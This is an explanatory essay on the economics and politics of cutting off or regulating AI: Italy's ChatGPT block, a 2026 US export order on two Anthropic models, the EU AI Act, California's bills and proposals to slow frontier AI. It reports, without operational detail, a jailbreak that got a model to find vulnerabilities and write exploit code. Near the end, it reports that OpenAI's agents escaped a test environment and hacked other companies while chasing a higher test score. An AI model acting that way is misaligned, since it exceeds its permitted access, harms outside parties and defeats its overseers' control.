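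Experienced users showed no systematic change in output, though they closed fewer issues (the bug reports and small tasks on a project's list), a fall of 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%. This result is again only weakly significant, but it is consistent with the 2023 paper, where most of the fall in releases came from people with older accounts. Both papers therefore contain some sign that experienced programmers struggled for a few days, but the larger study does not support the claim that Italian output halved.

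Losing ChatGPT could have helped beginners if it often misled them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, in which 52% of the answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner would probably miss more errors than an expert and take longer to fix the problems they caused. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The gain peaked on the second working day and then shrank, perhaps because beginners had regained access to ChatGPT.

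Kreitmeir and Raschky checked whether the approach of Easter had caused these patterns by repeating the analysis as if the block had begun a week earlier, and again for the working week before Good Friday in 2022. They found nothing similar in either case. But four days of public code can't show what a lasting ban would do, especially when people can get round it in minutes.

The 50% figure probably still circulates because it is easy to quote. Kreitmeir and Raschky finished the first paper on 20 April 2023, while the block was still in force and getting news coverage. Its abstract describes a fall in output and doesn't mention releases. The replacement came out under a different title in 2024, long after the block had ended, and its findings take several sentences to explain.

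### The effect on share prices

In a 2023 working paper, the accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and his co-authors looked at the stock market instead. They found that during the block, share returns were about 9% lower for Italian firms more exposed to generative AI than for less exposed firms.

Four weeks of lost profit can't explain a gap that large. If a firm's shares are worth 15 years of its profit, losing all of its profit for four weeks should lower their price by only about 0.5%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or something else may have pushed down the shares of technology firms at the same time. In the 2025 version, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Bertomeu and his co-authors concentrate on information processing, meaning how analysts and investors use news about companies. That is a narrower subject than the cost of the block to Italian firms,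 and the 9% should not be used as an estimate of that cost.

### What a cut-off could cost now

The version of ChatGPT that Italians lost access to in 2023 was far weaker than today's models. It answered questions in a chat window, and programmers had to copy its code into their own projects and test it themselves. Autonomous agents now write, run and correct code with little help, so programmers would lose much more if they were cut off today.

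Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how three generations of AI coding tools affected programmers' output. They combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on when each one used AI, and matched users with similar developers. Tools that complete code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project's code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

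The gain in finished products was much smaller. The same developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. On four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

If programmers lost all their AI tools and the gains simply reversed, commits would, by these figures, fall by roughly 64%, from 2.8 times their old level back to that level. Projects would fall by about 33% and releases by about 23%. The public might notice even less, since the extra apps hadn't increased total usage. But the loss could be larger than the gain, at least for a while, because a company that relies on agents may no longer employ enough programmers to do the work without them, or may have code that none of its staff understands.

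Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the work people still have to do, which delays everything else. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. The two are mostly complements, so adding more of one helps little when the other is scarce.

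A hypothetical project shows what this implies for a cut-off. Suppose its output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one. This is a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If A is 2 and H is 1, output is 1.21. Human effort is the bottleneck, so cutting the AI's contribution by a fifth, to 1.6, lowers output by only about 3%. Cutting it by three-quarters, to 0.5, halves output. On these assumptions, losing AI altogether would greatly reduce output, but losing only the newest model and keeping the previous one would reduce it slightly.

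### The American export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix security holes.

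Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order depended on nationality rather than location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, and users could not regain access through a VPN. As with encryption in the 1990s, a control on foreigners also restricted Americans.

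The department used an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds for the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

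Both grounds were open to challenge. The government had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the software itself stayed where it was. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to demand a licence for every foreigner. But the firm also thought the models' reported ability to help attackers gave the government some factual basis for its concern. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the order.

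The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including rivals' models, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could still use the other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and wanted its product back on sale.

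### How the order ended and what it cost

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

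The German broadcaster DW reported that the release followed Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, among other terms. The company published a longer list of commitments. It would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that had begun before the order, so not all of it was offered in exchange for lifting the controls.

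Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. These false alarms continued after the order ended. Anthropic said it would try to reduce them but didn't say how common they were.

Neither Anthropic's two announcements nor Mayer Brown's analysis gives a figure for the losses from the cut-off itself. They were probably small for most customers, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals kept working, so a customer lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, much like the hypothetical project that lost a fifth of its AI. The interruption may have mattered more to organisations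 using Mythos 5 to find security holes before attackers did.

The effect will also be harder to measure than it was in Italy. Austrian and French programmers kept ChatGPT while Italians lost it, which gave Kreitmeir and Raschky a comparison group. Anthropic cut off users in every country at once. Researchers could still compare customers who used Fable 5 heavily in its first three days with those who didn't, but early adopters of a new model probably differ from other people in many ways. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, American users would have been a better comparison group.

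### Austria's proposal

European officials objected to the order before anyone suggested that Anthropic should move. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the Commission's first reaction. *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (The Star, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, calling Europe "a trusted partner" and asking for cooperation on powerful models. The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring access.

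Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to Virkkunen urging EU countries to consider what he called the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). He proposed offering the company legal certainty, market access and capital. He didn't say whether he wanted a subsidiary, a shareholding or something else, and he admitted that people would doubt whether the idea was feasible.

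Pröll presented Europe as a better home for a company that cared about safety, rather than offering looser safety rules as a government in a race to the bottom would. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* quotes him as writing that Anthropic "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free". He wanted a supply that Washington couldn't cut off, much as the satellite makers did when they designed out American parts. Austria wasn't defecting from a shared control, since the American order was meant to exclude Austrians.

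Virkkunen's office had not replied publicly by 29 June. The Decoder called the proposal unrealistic, partly because it expected the Trump administration to retaliate and considered Anthropic a patriotic American company. Anthropic also could not have escaped the order simply by moving the two models to Vienna, because the order required a licence for any export of them. Europe's main leverage was its revenue, which American AI companies count on to help pay for training new models.

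The government lifted the order within days of the letter, which removed the most urgent reason to move. On 14 July a committee of the European Parliament questioned Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, about the security of its models and Europe's dependence on American ones. Anthropic had declined to send its head of public policy, and the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe". White's account of the hearing, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, doesn't mention relocation. There is no public sign that any of Anthropic's staff, computers or legal offices moved because of the Austrian proposal.

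Customers changing supplier is a more likely form of displacement. The AI investor Xiaoyin Qu told European companies that they could run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, where no foreign government could switch them off. The Decoder objects that this would replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, since Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models or change the licences. A company would still have any model it had already downloaded, but that model would fall behind as newer ones came out. Even a short cut-off can give customers a reason to keep a second supplier, which costs them money every year whether or not there is another cut-off.

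### The complaint about improvised orders

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. When the order ended, Anthropic again called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

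Another developer also wanted a more predictable process. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new models first to a small group of partners. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases. Unlike companies that choose to delay a model, it could not decide alone when to widen access.

The complaint has some support from older cases. Biogen preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities because Cambridge had already settled its argument over genetic engineering, and Hoechst lost years in Germany partly because the law didn't specify whether it could build its plant. AI companies faced a similar uncertainty in June 2026, since there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.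 The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish its own technical thresholds as a temporary export category.

But companies that help write a standard can shape it so that they meet it easily. Settled rules may also cost more in total than an occasional emergency order, because they always apply to every new model, whereas the June order affected two models for 18 days. And a government that learns of a dangerous flaw may not be able to wait for a long procedure. A law could give officials an emergency power while requiring them to state their evidence, review the order within a fixed time and hear the company's reply. This would address much of Anthropic's complaint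 and still let the government act the same day.

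## The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI laws

There is no public sign that any leading developer has left the EU or California because of their AI laws. Some companies predicted or threatened that developers would leave, during the more than three years the EU spent negotiating its AI Act and California's two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. Companies have held back several AI products from Europeans, and the EU has postponed part of the Act before it applied.

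### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assessing loan applicants, but suppliers must control the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Suppliers of chatbots mainly have to tell users they are dealing with AI. The Act places no new duties on most other AI.

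Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document each model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

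These duties are less strict than a licence requirement, but the penalties can amount to a ban. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million.

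Like the GDPR, the Act is a market-access rule. It covers any system or model that a company puts on the EU market, and foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

Firms may find it easier to avoid the Act by redesigning a product than by moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways firms might follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A company could present its system as giving advice that a person is free to ignore, then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI. It could also claim the exemptions for research or open-source software. Seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, and got similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms avoiding the AI Act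 in these ways, but most of the Act did not yet apply when they wrote.

### Why the cost estimates differ

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the supplier of a €170,000 high-risk system would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000–7,500 on having the system checked, together adding 5–9% to the price. The study behind that assessment also contained a much higher figure, 17%, which critics have often quoted. Yew and colleagues give 17% as the upper estimate of the extra development cost, and put the cost of making some systems comply at up to €400,000.

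The two percentages are based on different assumptions about what a company already does. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, explained that the 17% applied to a company with none of the required practices in place. A bank or medical device maker already tests its products and keeps records, so the Act adds less to its costs.

The estimates also differ in how much AI they cover. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS objected that most AI would not be high-risk. The Commission had expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If these systems account for a tenth of AI spending, a 17% overhead on them would add 1.7% to total AI spending.

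Most of the €400,000 is the price of a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and checking products. The study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000–330,000. A company does this once, so a firm with ten high-risk products would pay at most €33,000 for each. A start-up with one product would pay the full amount, so the Act may favour large firms, as the GDPR seems to have done.

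All these figures are forecasts made before ChatGPT's release. They leave out the rules on general-purpose models, which the member states and the European Parliament added during the negotiations. Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

### Threats to leave and products held back

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating those rules, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave, and that September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. *TIME* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The final Act does not treat them that way. Altman's remark makes more sense as part of that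 lobbying than as a forecast.

Companies have more often stayed in Europe and held back a particular product. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Product | EU delay became public | Law at issue | Later arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | June 2023 | GDPR, raised by the Irish regulator | July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | GDPR | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Spring 2025 |
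| Meta's Llama models that handle images | July 2024 | Unpredictable regulation, mainly the GDPR | No; the 2025 licence still excluded developers based in the EU |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | Digital Markets Act | December 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | June 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Not by October 2026 |

None of the companies in these cases mainly blamed the AI Act. Apple three times blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open up to rivals. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple cited the law when it first held back its AI features.

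In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said it would withhold its new assistant from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offer it there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act applies to Siri on all of these devices. The EU has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, but has not designated the Mac's. In this nearly controlled comparison, the Digital Markets Act therefore explains the difference in availability, rather than the AI Act.

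Apple says the EU wants it to give rival assistants nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including messages and purchases, without proper safeguards. Apple offered to build an intermediary to control that access and phase it in over 18 months, but the Commission refused. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a Commission spokesman replied that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards.

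Apple's explanation may not be the whole reason for the delay. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees it as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission and thought in October that it would last at least about five more months. A critic of the law quoted by Brussels Signal (2026) points out that holding back a flagship feature hurts Apple, which suggests that the burden is real. He adds that the result is less competition among AI assistants. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, expects more competition in the long run, arguing that access to phones would make it more profitable to found an AI company in Europe.

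Europeans lost several months' use of each product because of the delays, and developers in the EU cannot test their apps with the new Siri on an iPhone. Nobody has measured the effect on productivity. The list also leaves out products that companies decided never to launch in Europe without announcing it. But withholding a product is different from moving a business abroad. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe and can switch on the missing feature whenever it reaches an agreement, whereas a closed laboratory would be much harder to bring back.

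### The EU postpones its own rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

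The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Omnibus changed the Act. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act does not apply directly to machinery, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules instead. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

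Many supporters of the changes argued that they would make Europe more competitive. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak growth, called for a pause to the high-risk rules that September. When the Council adopted the Omnibus, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

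Late technical standards were also a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules. Companies can show that they comply by following these official standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its researchers keep updated. Without the standards, companies would have risked large fines under rules whose practical meaning was still unsettled. Hoechst's insulin plant in Germany shows how expensive such uncertainty can be.

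The worry behind the Omnibus was that European businesses faced stricter rules than businesses elsewhere, which is closer to the reasoning behind a race to the bottom than to defection in the strict sense. Few other governments had comparable rules, so the EU was not exploiting their restraint. But in a race to the bottom, the EU would probably have loosened the rules on frontier developers, the most mobile and valuable part of the industry. It kept their main duties, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. The delays seem mostly to correct an unworkable timetable. The machinery exemption is harder to classify, since it removes an overlap between two laws but also gives an important European industry something it wanted. If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again in 2027, when the standards are ready, the competitive explanation will become much more convincing.

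Enforcement against frontier developers has only begun. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. He also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters call on the Commission to be ready to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A month earlier, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, had reported criticism within the EU that enforcement was slow and under-resourced. A government can weaken a control through poor enforcement without changing the law, and this could matter more to developers than the Omnibus.

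### California's two bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have been the first American law to make developers limit catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

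Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used the models. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | Developers with models above the same computing limit and revenue over $500 million |
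| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not prohibited |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit | Published safety plan, reports on new models, reports of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

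SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AI companies have not left California in the numbers that some feared. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. In October 2025 California's attorney general announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state, but this was part of an agreement about its corporate restructuring, not a judgment on SB 53. Both companies still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Elon Musk decided in 2024 to move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and transgender pupils, and he supported SB 1047 a few weeks later.

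This doesn't prove that the warnings about SB 1047 were wrong, because SB 53 is much weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the new law mostly required them to continue doing so, and a $1 million fine is trivial for companies that large. The warnings may also have helped defeat the stricter bill, in which case the threat of companies leaving influenced the law without any of them having to leave. But Wiener's reply would still apply to a stricter law, and California also has a concentration of skilled workers, much as Cambridge did when Biogen was looking for a site.

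Companies that disliked state rules put their money into politics instead of relocating. In August 2025 Meta announced a political committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a national group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Trying to change a law this way costs a large company far less than leaving a cluster of expertise.

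### The federal attempt to override the states

The strongest pressure on state AI laws has come from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Supporters argued that companies can't compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a general override needs an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

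The United States still has no overarching federal AI law, Hajdari notes in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which Uuk links partly to voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their victory will probably make it harder to pass a federal law that overrides state AI rules without replacing them with strong federal ones.

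The campaign for Congress to override state AI laws is evidence that states were not competing to offer AI companies the weakest rules, because the companies would then have had little need for an override. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's. The federal government argues that strict rules will help China, and is using this defection argument to weaken controls that states adopted despite competition from their neighbours.

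### Whether smaller countries compete by being lax

A country with no frontier AI developer can compete for one simply by promising not to regulate it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) can be used to check how often governments do this. It covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition.

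Kenya and Nigeria, which have small AI industries, have drafted some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Their bills, like those of Chile and Brazil, would require providers to assess the risks of their systems. This is the opposite of what a race to the bottom would produce.

None of the four bills has become law, though, and a government gives up very little by drafting a strict bill. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. Its text closely followed the EU Act. Companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has no rules on general-purpose AI. Only the EU and South Korea have laws in force that make providers across the whole economy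 assess the risks of general-purpose AI models.

Weak rules are common, but governments do not necessarily keep them weak to attract business. Only 22% of the 382 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, and many governments rely on regulators they already had. The clearest sign of a competitive motive comes from Canada, where an expert attributed the lack of a general AI law to the government's priority on commercialisation. By contrast, the only binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates come from the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone that exists to attract foreign companies. Like the towns around Boston that adopted rules on genetic engineering, the centre seems to regard clear rules as compatible with attracting business.

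The mapping covers written rules, not motives or enforcement, and the researchers chose the countries instead of sampling them at random. It leaves out the United States and China, which have the most to gain from frontier AI. It provides good evidence that smaller countries are not generally advertising lax rules, but little evidence about the governments whose defection would matter most.

### Foreign companies that follow the EU rules

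The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their public disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest non-EU group. Hajdari describes this as a sign of a new Brussels effect.

That percentage represents few companies. Only 13% of the sample had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those companies cited the Act. By a rough calculation, that is about 205 companies, of which about 96 were based outside the EU and about 34 in the United States. The companies outside the EU make up about 3% of the whole sample. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company complies with it, and many of these foreign companies probably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway.

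The behaviour of frontier developers is more informative. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to at least parts of it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code went beyond the Act, but it still operates in Europe and the Act still binds it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers that had signed the European code as meeting the state's requirements. It would have had little reason to ask for this if it had expected to escape the EU rules.

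The code's effect on AI sold outside Europe depends on whether it changes the paperwork or the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork only for Europe, which costs little because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. Under the GDPR, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their data storage systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. The other argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The first argument seems right for documents and the second for safety training. Firms have already made separate versions of other digital products for Europe, as The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* points out, so the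 effect will probably be limited to safeguards that a developer can't cheaply switch off elsewhere.

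## Proposals to slow frontier AI

The EU and California regulate how companies test, document and sell AI models, but neither requires them to develop models more slowly. In 2026 some of the companies began to ask for a slowdown. They were mainly worried about automated AI research, in which AI models do most of the work of building their successors and progress may become too fast for people to check.

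### What the companies proposed

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

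A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace in September and that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. They also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks after Amodei's call there were still no new laws, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

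*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They could not use a much more capable model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

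Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

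OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggest measuring ability by perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces that idea to a proposal Pachocki had made a week earlier. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but developers can make a model much better at practical tasks without making it better at predicting text. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what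 would happen to a developer that broke it.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, but businesses that customise small models could not. In June he had warned that too much regulation could erase America's six-to-nine-month lead over China, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

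The point about fixed costs has some support, since the GDPR seems to have favoured large firms and the AI Act may do the same. But Amodei's plan targets frontier developers, and a law could exempt small companies by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, as California's does. However, a computing threshold set today could cover many more companies once computing is cheaper.

Anthropic also has commercial interests in this debate. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for slower development in a June report. These interests are a reason to check the details of its proposals carefully, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues independently assessed the July letter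 and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. One more year is worthwhile as long as

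δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The expected loss from the first year of AI is then 6% of a year's consumption (1% times 6), which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10.

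How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so they should not use AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

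In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
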